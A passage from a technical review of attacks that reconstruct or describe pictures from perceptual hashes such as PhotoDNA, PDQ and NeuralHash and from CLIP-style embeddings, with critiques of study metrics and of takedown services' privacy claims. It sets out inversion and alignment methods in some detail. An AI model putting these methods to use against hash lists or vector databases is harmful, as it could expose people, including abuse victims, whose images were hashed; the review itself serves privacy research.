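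Microsoft describes the PhotoDNA hash as "not reversible" on its page about the technology, and in March 2026 it still told customers in its *PhotoDNA FAQ* that their hashes "cannot be reverse engineered". In a strict sense this must be true. A greyscale thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 32,768 bits and a PhotoDNA hash takes up 1,152, so on average 2³¹⁶¹⁶ different thumbnails share each hash, and no method can tell from the hash alone which was the original. But nearly all of those thumbnails look like static, and an attacker can ignore any that don't look like photographs.

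A compiled copy of PhotoDNA had leaked by 2021, so anyone could hash as many pictures as they liked. That year, in *Inverting PhotoDNA*, Athalye used pairs of pictures and their hashes to train Ribosome, a neural network that takes the 144 numbers of a hash and produces a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. The picture is in colour, but PhotoDNA converts images to greyscale before hashing them, so the colours are guesses.

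The results depended on the training pictures. When Athalye trained the network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it tended to produce faces even if the original showed something else. A network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, could still produce a recognisable outline of a face. A third was trained on 100,000 pictures from Reddit. Many of these were "image unavailable" notices, and traces of the notices appeared in some of its output. Training on a mixture of all three collections worked well for many kinds of picture. Athalye calls the best results "thumbnail-quality" and says that rough body shapes and faces can be recovered. Athalye chose most of the published examples for their quality, included five random ones for comparison, and gives no numerical scores.

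### Four hashes and a thousand celebrities

Hawkes and colleagues carried out the first inversion attacks on PDQ and NeuralHash. They also attacked PhotoDNA and aHash, a simple function that shrinks a picture to 8 by 8 cells and records which cells are brighter than average.

They used Pix2Pix, a network that translates one kind of image into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other:

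1. The attacker draws each hash as a small grid, with a black or white square for each bit. PhotoDNA's numbers become shades of grey.
2. The generator turns the grid into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.
3. The discriminator receives the grid together with either the real photograph or the generated picture, and learns to tell which it has.
4. The generator learns to fool the discriminator while keeping its pixels close to those of the real photograph.

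Hawkes and colleagues trained the system on only 1,000 CelebA portraits, which took about 86 hours on a graphics card released in 2015. They report that the output shows hair colour, hair length, face shape and some of the background, though it doesn't match the original perfectly.

To score the attack, they hashed each original and its reconstruction with the same function and calculated the percentage of bits that matched, which they call perceptual similarity. They did this for three functions, leaving out PhotoDNA because its hashes consist of larger numbers rather than single bits. The last column below converts their PDQ scores into Hamming distances.

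| Hash the attacker had | Mean similarity by aHash | By NeuralHash | By PDQ | PDQ bits that differ: mean (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 68.1% | 57.7% | 108 (72) |
| PDQ | 65.6% | 59.9% | 54.8% | 116 (78) |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 72.6% | 53.2% | 120 (84) |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 73.9% | 61.3% | 99 (70) |

The recommended thresholds for PDQ range from 32 to 70 bits, so a platform that used PDQ would match almost none of these reconstructions to their originals. The only exception is the best reconstruction, made from a PhotoDNA hash, which just reaches the loosest threshold.

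### What does a similarity of 54.8% mean?

Two unrelated photographs agree in about half their PDQ bits, so a score of about 50% is expected by chance. Hawkes and colleagues treat each matching bit as a matching feature of the image, which would make a score of 50% mean that half the features had been recovered. The mean score for PDQ is only 4.8 percentage points above 50%.

Those 4.8 points may not come from the hash either. CelebA portraits share a layout, with a head in the middle of the frame, which makes their hashes more alike. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, a black border alone raised the average agreement between unrelated photographs by 2.1 points. Measuring the agreement between random pairs of portraits would help check this, but Hawkes and colleagues report no such baseline.

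Even that check would be too lenient. Suppose each PDQ bit has its more common value in 54.8% of portraits. Two random portraits would then agree in only 50.5% of their bits on average, since 0.548² + 0.452² ≈ 0.505. But a generator that always produced the same face, with the more common value in every bit, would match 54.8% of the target's bits. A better baseline would give the generator the hash of a different person's portrait and compare its output with the original target. If the right hash gave a closer match than the wrong one, the improvement would have to come from information in the hash.

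A high share of matching bits can also be misleading. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, blended 250 photographs of ordinary objects and adjusted the proportions until the blend's NeuralHash came close to a chosen target's. On average, the blends matched their targets in about 80% of the bits, compared with 72.6% for the reconstructions of Hawkes and colleagues. Although the blends often shared some colours and shapes with the target, they were overlays of unrelated photographs and didn't show the same thing.

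The comparison between hashes is more informative, because Hawkes and colleagues used the same kind of portraits and the same training for all four. Judged by aHash, the pictures rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes score 21 points higher than those rebuilt from PDQ hashes. The portraits' shared layout would raise both scores, so it can't easily explain the gap. The generator therefore seems to get a good deal of information about the particular portrait from a PhotoDNA hash. For PDQ, the average score is weak evidence that the generator recovered anything.

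The low score may reflect a weak attack, so it doesn't show that PDQ is safe. An attacker can make a picture with a given PDQ hash without training a model. Each bit records whether the strength of one of 256 waves of light and dark is above the median, so the attacker can add up the waves, giving each one a positive strength if its bit is 1 and a negative strength if its bit is 0. The sum should have almost exactly the given hash, though it may not look like a photograph. By comparison, the hashes of the pictures from Pix2Pix differ from the hashes they were made from in 116 of 256 bits on average.

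Pix2Pix probably did poorly on PDQ because of how the hash was drawn as a grid. In aHash's grid, a white square in the top left corner means that the top left of the picture is bright, but each square in PDQ's grid describes a wave that runs across the whole picture. The generator therefore has to learn the cosine transform from 1,000 examples. Hawkes and colleagues make a similar point about NeuralHash, whose bits don't correspond to positions in the picture either.

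### Varied photographs

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained their own network, similar in design to Athalye's, to turn hashes into 64-by-64-pixel pictures, and tested it on the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CelebA, and STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles).

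They scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Hash | Length in bits | Digits | Faces | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 | not given | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Madden and colleagues got no meaningful reconstructions of STL-10 photographs, even after converting them to black and white to make the task easier. The attack had some success on digits and faces, but only against PhotoDNA hashes, and they could not match the rebuilt faces to the real ones. They conclude that perceptual hashes protect privacy well enough in practice.

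Madden and colleagues explain Athalye's success by saying, incorrectly, that Ribosome was tested only on CelebA portraits. Athalye also shows results on COCO scenes and Reddit pictures. Their stronger objection is that a picture can look like a good reconstruction of a face without allowing anyone to recognise the person. Athalye didn't test whether people could be recognised, and Madden and colleagues appear to have judged this by eye. They report no trial with human viewers or face recognition software.

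SSIM scores also need a baseline, because any two centred portraits are somewhat alike. The fairest comparisons are again between hashes of the same pictures. Longer hashes gave much higher scores on every collection.

### Why faces are easier than street scenes

Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate what the hash contributes from what the network already knows. The attacker starts with a set of plausible pictures. The hash F(x) then rules out every picture x whose hash differs from the one received, h. Madden and colleagues trained their network to minimise the squared error in the pixels, and the best possible answer to that task is the average of all the pictures that remain, weighted by how likely each one is:

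$$\hat{x}(h) = E[\,x \mid F(x)=h\,]$$

The average of the remaining pictures is a blurred but recognisable face if they are all portraits with the head in the same place, but a grey smear if they include a ship, a horse and a lorry with similar patterns of light and dark. A longer hash usually leaves fewer pictures to average, so it can compensate for a more varied collection. This fits the table, where scores rise with hash length and fall as the pictures become more varied.

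However, a shorter hash can allow closer reconstructions than a longer one. Hawkes and colleagues reconstructed images more closely from aHash's 64 bits than from PDQ's 256, by all three of their measures. The aHash bits already form a crude picture, and a network can use them with very little training.

A GAN or another modern image generator avoids the smear by producing one plausible picture instead of the average. This makes the output look much better without making it more accurate. Suppose that a perfect generator picks a picture x′ at random from those that fit the hash, in proportion to how likely they are. Its average squared error is

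$$E\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 = 2\,E\lVert x-\hat{x}(h)\rVert^2$$

On average, the sharp picture's squared error is twice the blurred one's. The generator has to fill in the eyelashes, skin texture and anything else that the hash doesn't determine. Viewers can't tell which details it filled in, and may trust the sharp picture more than the blurred one.

Generators stronger than Pix2Pix should still help attackers, because they model real photographs far more accurately. An attacker could also generate many candidates, hash them all and keep the one whose hash is closest to the released hash, which doesn't require access to the original. But if two plausible faces have the same hash, the attacker can't tell which of them the client photographed, even with a perfect generator. Neither Hawkes and colleagues nor Madden and colleagues measured how often plausible faces share a hash.

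For PhotoDNA, the evidence supports Athalye's claim that a hash reveals rough outlines, at least when the attacker knows what kind of picture to expect. It doesn't show that strangers could identify the person in the picture. The evidence for reconstruction from PDQ and NeuralHash is much weaker.

Random errors in the hash don't necessarily prevent inversion. Madden and colleagues proposed flipping some of the bits as a defence, and their sample face reconstructions changed visibly when they flipped 10%. But on STL-10, flipping 10% left the average SSIM unchanged for all three hashes. Flipping 30% cut PhotoDNA's score from 0.41 to 0.21. In a PDQ hash, flipping 30% would change about 77 bits and push every true copy past the usual matching thresholds.

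### What takedown services tell their users

The dispute has practical consequences for Take It Down, NCMEC's takedown service for people pictured as minors. Hawkes and colleagues inspected the site's code and confirmed that it uses PDQ. In 2023, Take It Down received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes. NCMEC tells users in the site's FAQ that nobody could use a hash to produce the image.

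Hawkes and colleagues call this answer "fundamentally wrong". They wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 and received no reply. In July 2026, NCMEC was still telling users that images and videos "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values". Participating platforms receive the hashes to search for copies, according to a handout that NCMEC (2026) updated in June.

StopNCII, the equivalent service for adults, may expose its users to more risk. According to StopNCII.org's *FAQ*, it hashes photographs with PDQ or PhotoDNA and shares the hashes with partner companies, including new ones as they join. Athalye's results with PhotoDNA are directly relevant because the training pictures from Reddit included adult material and the demonstration recovered rough body shapes. Hawkes and colleagues tested only celebrity portraits.

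NCMEC's answer is right if it means that nobody can recover the exact photograph, but it goes beyond the evidence if it means that a hash reveals nothing visible. The claim that PDQ hashes yield a good approximation of the picture also goes beyond the evidence. Anyone who sees a hash on these lists already knows that the picture is probably intimate. Beyond that, users would most fear being recognised, and no experiment has shown that someone could be recognised from a PDQ hash.

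The lists also allow an attack that requires no reconstruction. Someone who has both a hash list and a copy of an intimate picture can hash the copy and check whether that hash is on the list. An abuser with access to a platform's list could learn this way that the victim had reported the picture. Neither service mentions this attack in its answers about its hashes.

Hawkes and colleagues recommend that users report only pictures that are already online or that they have serious reason to expect someone will soon upload. A person facing blackmail could still use the service, but the advice would discourage people from hashing pictures as a precaution. Given how little the PDQ experiment recovers, following it may leave some users less protected overall. Hawkes and colleagues would prefer private set intersection, a technical remedy in which platforms learn only about the hashes that match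 pictures they store.

### Guessing the subject without rebuilding the picture

An attacker may only want to know whether a picture shows a dog, a protest or a gun. This is easier than rebuilding the picture, because a few bits of information about the subject are enough.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the subject of a picture from its 96-bit NeuralHash. With 1,000 possible classes, its first guess was right 4.34% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. When they grouped the classes into 85 broader categories, it was right 8.76% of the time, against 1.18% by chance. For the easiest classes, accuracy reached 52%.

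A typical guess was therefore still wrong more than nine times in ten. An operator could not rely on a single guess to tell what a person's photograph shows, but could use the guesses to decide which of a million photographs to examine first. The hashes also reveal more about some subjects than others, so people who photograph easily recognised subjects lose more privacy than the average suggests.

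Bhatia and Meng showed that even a small collection of labelled pictures is enough. When they gradually faded one photograph into another, the NeuralHash changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. They reasoned that if a blend of known hashes reproduces an unknown hash, the unknown picture probably resembles the pictures in the blend. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker hashes 500 pictures with known labels, 50 from each of ten classes, and writes each bit as −1 or 1.
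2. It looks for weights p_i that bring the weighted sum of the known hashes h_i as close as possible to the unknown hash h*:

$$\min_{p}\ \Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{500} p_i h_i - h^* \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{500} |p_i| = 1$$

3. An additional term in the calculation favours solutions that rely on only a few pictures.
4. The attacker adds up the sizes of the weights for each class and chooses the class with the largest total.

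Bhatia and Meng tested this on the hashes of 1,000 other pictures, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was clearly above that overall but varied widely between classes. Uncluttered pictures with a clear subject leaked the most. Because they present the results class by class, there is no single number to compare with those of Struppek and colleagues.

As a fix, they suggest feeding the NeuralHash into SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Identical NeuralHashes still give identical outputs, but different ones give unrelated outputs. With this change, accuracy fell to about 10%. The fix works only for a service that looks for identical hashes, as Apple planned to do. A service that uses PDQ with a distance threshold would no longer find edited copies. The fix also doesn't stop the matching attack, because an adversary can run its own target picture through both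 functions.

An earlier study, *Privacy Verification of PhotoDNA Based on Machine Learning* (Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai, 2019), reported a classification accuracy of 57.20% and concluded that PhotoDNA resists such attacks. That accuracy is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't give the chance level. With two equally common classes, 57.20% would be slightly better than guessing, but with ten it would be nearly six times as good. Struppek and colleagues' 4.34% is much lower, yet it shows a substantial leak. Even if the PhotoDNA classifier failed, others might succeed, since Athalye's later reconstructions suggest that the hashes contain information the classifier could have used.

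### Deep hashes that group pictures by person

Some systems train a neural network to give similar binary codes to all the pictures in one class. In a face search system, each class is a person, so the codes of one person's photographs cluster around a centre, a code typical of that person. NeuralHash, by contrast, aims to give the same code to copies of one picture.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing*, use these clusters to generate faces of the people in the training data. Their attacker can submit pictures and see the resulting codes, but never sees a code from the private collection. The attack has four stages:

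1. The attacker submits photographs of other people. The network has learned to place faces near its training centres, so the codes of strangers tend to gather there too.
2. A clustering algorithm estimates the centres from those codes.
3. The attacker labels each photograph with its nearest centre and trains a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and gradually removes it, to produce faces for each label.
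4. It generates 40 candidates for each centre, keeps the five whose codes fit best and refines them.

Zhao and colleagues used a separate face recognition network to identify the person in each rebuilt picture. The private collection contained 100 celebrities from CelebA, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time. With 64-bit codes, the network identified the intended person in 79.6% of cases. The attacker's photographs usually came from the same dataset as the private ones. Using photographs from a different dataset lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 56.0% on a smaller set of celebrities.

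The result depended on the estimated centres as well as the generator. When random codes replaced those centres, accuracy on CelebA fell to 22.8%. Even that figure is partly due to the scoring method, which chose the best-fitting pairing of random codes with real centres. The paired codes differed in about 23 of 64 bits, whereas unrelated codes would differ in about 32.

The attacker's accuracy rose from 40.0% with 16-bit codes to 64.4% with 32 bits and 79.6% with 64 bits, then fell to 72.2% with 128 bits. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the sparser space of longer codes, which makes the search harder.

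The attack recovers a prototype of each person, a face that a recognition network matches to them. It doesn't recover a particular photograph with its pose, clothes and background, and it doesn't start from a photograph's hash. An adversary with such a hash could look for the nearest centre and generate a face for it, which might be enough to identify the person. This would require a hash trained to group pictures by identity. PDQ wasn't trained this way, so it has no personal centres to estimate.

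## What can be read from a general-purpose learned embedding?

General-purpose encoders such as CLIP give similar vectors to pictures that show similar things, such as two kitchens. Their vectors are also much longer than perceptual hashes. At the usual 32 bits per number, a 768-number CLIP vector takes up 24,576 bits, 96 times as many as a PDQ hash. We should therefore expect these vectors to reveal more. How much more depends on whether the attacker wants to reconstruct the picture or only describe it, and on what else the attacker has.

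### Three routes back to a picture

In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed pictures from a network's internal features by adjusting the pixels until the features matched. A year later, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to turn features into pictures directly. Attackers still use both methods, along with a newer one based on image generators.

To optimise an image, the attacker starts from noise and looks for a picture x whose embedding F(x) is as close as possible to the given embedding e:

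$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \ \lVert F(x) - e\rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty R(x) discourages pictures that don't look natural. Each step uses the encoder's gradient to work out how to change every pixel, so the attacker normally needs a copy of the encoder. A copy is easy to get for CLIP, whose weights are public, but not for a commercial API. A harder problem is that a picture that looks like static can have almost exactly the right embedding. LeakyCLIP, a 2025 attack on CLIP, therefore fine-tunes a copy of the encoder to be less sensitive to such patterns, optimises the picture against that copy and cleans up the result with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. LeakyCLIP is meant to extract training pictures from captions, so it also maps text embeddings to image embeddings.

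The attacker can train a decoder, as Athalye did for PhotoDNA, just by querying the encoder for the embeddings of many of the attacker's own pictures. The decoder's output again tends to be a blurred average.

The attacker can instead use the embedding to steer a diffusion model. IP-Adapter, a small add-on for Stable Diffusion, converts CLIP embeddings into the form the generator normally uses for text prompts. The attacker trains only the add-on, because the generator has already been trained to produce photographs and supplies the details that the embedding lacks.

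Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TrustCLIP*, used a decoder and an IP-Adapter to reconstruct scene photographs from their CLIP features. The typical pixel error was about 19% of the full brightness range for the decoder and 21% for the IP-Adapter. But the IP-Adapter's pictures were closer to the originals on DreamSim, a measure trained on human judgements of similarity, with a mean distance of 0.21 compared with 0.36 for the decoder. Hash inversion involves the same trade-off between blurred averages and sharp guesses. Both attacks used 257 vectors per picture, whereas a search service usually stores one.

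### Getting a description instead

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, try to recover words from a single vector per picture. Their attacker can't run the victim's encoder, but does have some pictures whose embeddings it knows. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks an encoder of its own, a large CLIP model, and trains a retriever on about 122,000 captioned photographs from the COCO collection. It breaks the captions into short tags such as "wooden table", and the retriever learns to rank tags by how well they fit an embedding.
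2. It runs the pictures with known embeddings through its own encoder. This gives two matrices with one row per picture: V holds the victim's embeddings and A holds the attacker's.
3. It finds the matrix W that brings VW as close as possible to A:

$$\min_W \lVert A - VW\rVert^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top A$$

4. It multiplies an unknown embedding e by W. The product eW approximates the vector that its own encoder would have computed for the picture.
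5. The retriever returns the ten tags that fit this vector best, and a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, writes captions from them.

Step 3 aligns the two spaces by ordinary linear regression, so it takes a single calculation. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 500 COCO photographs, with embeddings from two commercial APIs (Google's, labelled Gemini, and Cohere's) and two open models (Nomic and CLIP).

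The retriever rarely found the exact tags. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed below 0.25 even with 10,000 aligned pairs. Chen and colleagues argue that near misses matter too, since "kitchen chair" reveals almost as much as "dining chair". When they also accepted any of the 50 tags closest to a correct one, F1 rose to about 0.8.

That 0.8 measures agreement with the tags the attacker's own encoder would have retrieved, so it mainly shows that alignment loses little. Agreement with tags from the human captions was substantially lower. The test is also lenient, because with 30 reference tags and 50 neighbours each, up to 1,500 tags count as correct. The score would be easier to interpret alongside the score for tags retrieved for a different picture.

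One test photograph shows a small kitchen and dining area with metal shelves. The attack retrieved tags such as "kitchen table", "open kitchen" and "apartment kitchen". Chen and colleagues also had an image generator draw a rough picture from the aligned embedding and asked a vision-language model to list the objects in it. Six of the nine objects listed were in the photograph, including a table, chairs, cabinets and a sink. The list also included a stove and a potted plant that weren't in the photograph, and it omitted the refrigerator, microwave and sofa. The embedding clearly revealed a kitchen, but the generator could have added the table and sink simply because kitchens usually have them. Across the test set, the three models identified the type of scene well, with an F1 of about 0.75 to 0.88, but two of them did very poorly at identifying exactly how objects were arranged.

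### Is one leaked pair enough?

Chen and colleagues conclude that image embeddings remain vulnerable even if only a single data point leaks. They base this on ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two sentences by the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, allowing gaps, relative to the sentences' lengths. Identical sentences score 100. The attack's captions scored nearly 50 with 10,000 leaked pairs and above 20 with one, when compared with captions that a language model had written from the true tags.

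To interpret the 20, we need to know what a caption would score if the attacker had no embedding at all. The formula for W supplies the answer. With one pair, V has a single row v₁ and VᵀV has no inverse, so the calculation has to use the pseudo-inverse, its standard replacement. For vectors of length 1, this gives

$$W = v_1^\top a_1 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad eW = (e \cdot v_1)\,a_1$$

For any victim picture, the aligned vector points in the direction of a₁, the attacker's embedding of the leaked picture, or in the opposite direction if e · v₁ is negative. Embeddings from one encoder usually have positive cosine similarities with each other, so the retriever returns the same tags nearly every time. If the leaked picture shows a dog on a beach, the attack describes nearly every victim's picture as a dog on a beach.

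The score of just over 20 is therefore roughly that of a caption written without the victim's embedding. Such a caption still scores above zero because captions share many small words. For example, one of the human captions for the kitchen photograph reads "A kitchen with a wooden table surrounded by black chairs." The invented caption "A man with a red hat standing by a bus" also contains "a", "with", "a" and "by", in that order. Four of the ten words in each sentence match, so the score is 40. A caption made from the most common tags in the collection might score higher on average than one about an arbitrary leaked picture, so the true baseline could be above 20.

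The evidence for a leak is the rise from just over 20 to nearly 50 as the attacker gets more pairs. The improvement is substantial but requires many pictures. With b pairs, every aligned vector is a weighted sum of b known embeddings, so ten pairs let the attacker tell victims apart along at most ten directions. The inverse in the formula can exist only if there are at least as many pairs as numbers in the victim's vector, which means 768 pairs for the CLIP and Nomic models, 1,408 for Google's and 1,536 for Cohere's.

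The attack scored between 10 and 30 against human-written captions, depending on the number of pairs. DeepSeek scored 54 when given the true tags.

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on 500 pictures from nocaps, a collection built around objects that COCO's captions don't cover. Half were fairly close to COCO and half were further away.

| Victim's encoder | Captions, closer to COCO | Captions, further away | Tags, closer to COCO | Tags, further away |
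|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 38.7 | 36.1 | 47.1 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 38.3 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| Gemini | 38.2 | 35.0 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Nomic | 34.9 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 34.1 |

All the figures are ROUGE-L scores against human captions or the tags taken from them. On unfamiliar pictures, the captions lost 3 to 4 points and the tags lost 4 to 7. The small words that all captions share probably make the caption loss smaller. Caption scores are higher on nocaps than on COCO, perhaps because nocaps has more human captions per picture and the scoring uses the best match. The two collections therefore can't be compared directly, but the modest drop within nocaps suggests that an attacker doesn't need training pictures that closely resemble the victim's.

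### When does an attacker need pairs?

An attacker who can run the victim's encoder can make 10,000 pairs from public photographs with an ordinary API account, instead of waiting for a leak. If the encoder also embeds text, as CLIP does, the attacker can skip the alignment and compare the stolen vector with the embeddings of phrases such as "a hospital room" or "a protest". Someone who steals a vector database and knows which encoder produced its vectors is therefore in a much stronger position than the attacker Chen and colleagues describe.

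An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can sometimes infer it from the vector's length. A vector of 1,408 numbers suggests Google's model, but many encoders produce 768. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows how to identify the encoder behind a text search service without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends queries and compares the documents returned with those each candidate encoder would retrieve from the same public collection. Any difference rules out that candidate. The method works only if the right encoder is among the candidates.

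If the encoder is private and no pairs have leaked, the attacker has only a pile of vectors. For text, even that can be enough. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, start from the conjecture that well-trained encoders arrange the same kind of material in roughly the same pattern, however different their coordinates. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator on two collections of embeddings computed from different texts by different encoders. The training imposes three main requirements:

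- Translated vectors must be indistinguishable from real vectors in the target space, as judged by a second network that tries to tell them apart.
- Translating a vector there and back must return it to where it started.
- Translation must preserve the similarities between vectors.

With a million texts on each side, the candidate nearest to a translated vector, out of 8,192, was the correct one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the encoders. Jha and colleagues then ran an existing tool for inverting text embeddings on the translated vectors of 50 corporate emails. For the most favourable pair of encoders, a language model judged that the output revealed some information from 80% of the emails.

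Training took between one and seven days on a graphics card and often failed. When the two encoders were unrelated, only 3 of 15 runs succeeded within a fixed budget. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gets similar or better results in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, with about 26,000 embeddings on each side:

1. The attacker sorts each collection into 20 clusters and calculates the cosine similarities between cluster centres, Sᴬ in one space and Sᴮ in the other.
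2. It looks for the pairing π of clusters under which the two tables of similarities agree best:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j} S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

3. It repeats this 30 times and describes every vector by its similarities to the paired centres, which gives both collections a common set of coordinates.
4. It matches each vector with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other collection and calculates the rotation that best maps one set to the other.
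5. It applies the rotation, finds new neighbours and repeats the fit until the match stops improving.

The right candidate came first in at least 96% of cases for every pair of encoders. The success of a plain rotation suggests that operators could not protect their vectors by applying a secret rotation to all of them. Search would still work, because the rotation leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, but Dar's method uses those same similarities to match the clusters, so it should be able to undo the rotation.

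There is much less evidence for images. Dar tested only text, and the only encoder Jha and colleagues tested that handles images was CLIP, where they mainly used its sentence embeddings. Translation from CLIP into one text encoder found the right candidate 72% of the time, but translation into two others almost never did. In one test, they translated caption embeddings from a text-only encoder into CLIP's space and searched 5,000 photographs. The right photograph was among the first 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself and 0.3% by chance. However, CLIP already places pictures and text in a shared space, and the test did not involve translating a picture's embedding, which an attacker with image vectors from an unknown encoder would have to do.

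The attacker would also need its own collection of broadly the same kinds of pictures. When Jha and colleagues applied translators trained on Wikipedia material to medical records, the right record ranked first only 1% to 60% of the time for unrelated encoders. An attacker who had trained on holiday photographs might have similar trouble with a clinic's scans.

### One vector or hundreds

Many encoders divide a picture into small squares, called patches, and compute a vector for each. Search services normally keep one pooled vector for the whole picture, but multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually use the patch vectors. The CLIP model that Athanasiou and colleagues used produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. That is 263,168 numbers, more than the 150,528 colour values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

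*Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which strangers receive such vectors. In systems such as Petals, volunteers pool their computers to run a model too large for any single machine. Each computer runs a few layers and passes its output to the next, so a curious participant sees the embeddings of other people's pictures.

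To find out where the information is stored, Luo and colleagues hid one patch of a picture and checked which embeddings changed. In the early layers, the change was mostly confined to the embedding at the same position. An attacker can therefore rebuild the picture patch by patch. The attacker submits its own pictures to collect pairs of patches and embeddings, trains one small network to turn an embedding into a patch, and uses further networks to smooth the assembled picture. Otherwise, the attacker would have to process all the embeddings together, about 1.7 million numbers for one of the models.

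The number of embeddings mattered most. Luo and colleagues enlarged the same small pictures to different sizes, so that a Qwen 2.5 model split them into more patches even though they contained no more detail. The figures are the average error of the rebuilt pictures as a share of the full colour range.

| Embeddings per picture | Animals and vehicles | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| 25 | 10.8% | 10.4% |
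| 81 | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| 324 | 6.6% | 6.3% |

Deeper in the model, the information spreads across positions and the patch-by-patch attack weakens. By the 28th layer, the error for animals and vehicles with 324 embeddings had risen from 6.6% to 8.3%. Luo and colleagues then switched to a diffusion model guided by all the embeddings together. It produced plausible pictures of the right kind of thing at every layer, but usually got the precise shapes and positions wrong. An attacker can expect roughly the same from one pooled vector. Both attacks produced pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels and did worse when the victim's pictures differed greatly from the training set.

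### A trained defence

Athanasiou and colleagues designed TrustCLIP to remove from the patch vectors what an attacker needs to redraw the picture while keeping what a legitimate service needs. A small network f changes each vector z before it leaves the device:

$$P(z) = z + f(z)$$

They train f together with the service's own model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

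The first term is the service's error on its task. The second is an IP-Adapter's error in reconstructing the picture. Because the second term is subtracted, an f that makes the reconstruction error larger lowers the total.

For recognising 397 kinds of scene, the cost was small. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.8%, while random noise of the same size would have cut it to 12.5%. The protection looks very different depending on the attack:

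| Attack | Typical pixel error, unprotected | Protected | DreamSim distance, unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 21% | 29% | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Plain decoder | 19% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Athanasiou and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker by retraining the IP-Adapter on protected vectors, but its pixel error fell only from 29% to 28%. The plain decoder, which the defence was not trained against, loses almost no pixel accuracy. They count it as a failed attack because its pictures were poor to begin with. A real attacker would choose whichever method works better, so the fair comparison is between the best result without protection, a distance of 0.21, and the best with it, 0.45. TrustCLIP helps, but much less than one would conclude from the 0.80.

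They also argue that no attacker can recover more than the protected vectors contain. This is true, but P has as many outputs as inputs, and its training doesn't force it to destroy information. P may partly rearrange the information into a form the IP-Adapter can't use. An attacker who knew P could try to reverse it before attempting reconstruction.

The trade-off is less favourable for a model that answers questions about pictures. A mild version of the defence raised the DreamSim distance from 0.32 to 0.39 and lowered the score on a standard question-answering test from 79.2 to 76.3. Scores fell most on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as identifying posters, counting and reading text. A stronger version raised the distance to 0.62 but lowered scores considerably on most tests.

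TrustCLIP leaves much of the content readable by design. In a test on celebrity portraits, a face detector found a face in 70.2% of the pictures rebuilt from ordinary CLIP vectors and in 19.8% of those rebuilt from protected ones. Even the unprotected reconstructions rarely resembled the right person closely enough for face recognition, which becomes a serious threat only when the encoder was trained on faces. A simple classifier could still read hair colour from the protected vectors with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 91.4% from the ordinary ones. The scene test gave a similar result, because a vector that lets the service recognise a bedroom or a hospital room lets an attacker do so too.

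### Why similarity search reveals content

A retrieval service needs similar pictures to have nearby embeddings. Suppose an encoder places any two pictures of kitchens within an angle θ of each other, and every other picture more than θ from any kitchen. A search for kitchens then works perfectly, and an attacker with one labelled photograph of a kitchen can recognise every kitchen in the database. Real encoders don't separate pictures this cleanly, but the attacker can make up for this with more labelled photographs. The attacker runs the same search as the service, but searches its own collection instead of the service's.

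Chen and colleagues make this point about tags, and it explains why their attack can still describe a picture when it fails to find the exact tags. The neighbours of a PDQ hash are mostly copies of one picture, so an attacker must already have a copy to learn what it shows. With CLIP, the neighbours are other pictures of the same sort of thing, which are easy to find for almost any subject, so an attacker with a general collection can learn that a private photograph shows a kitchen. With labelled photographs of the flats in one building, the attacker might also learn whose kitchen it is.

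## How much of a face can be recovered from its embedding?

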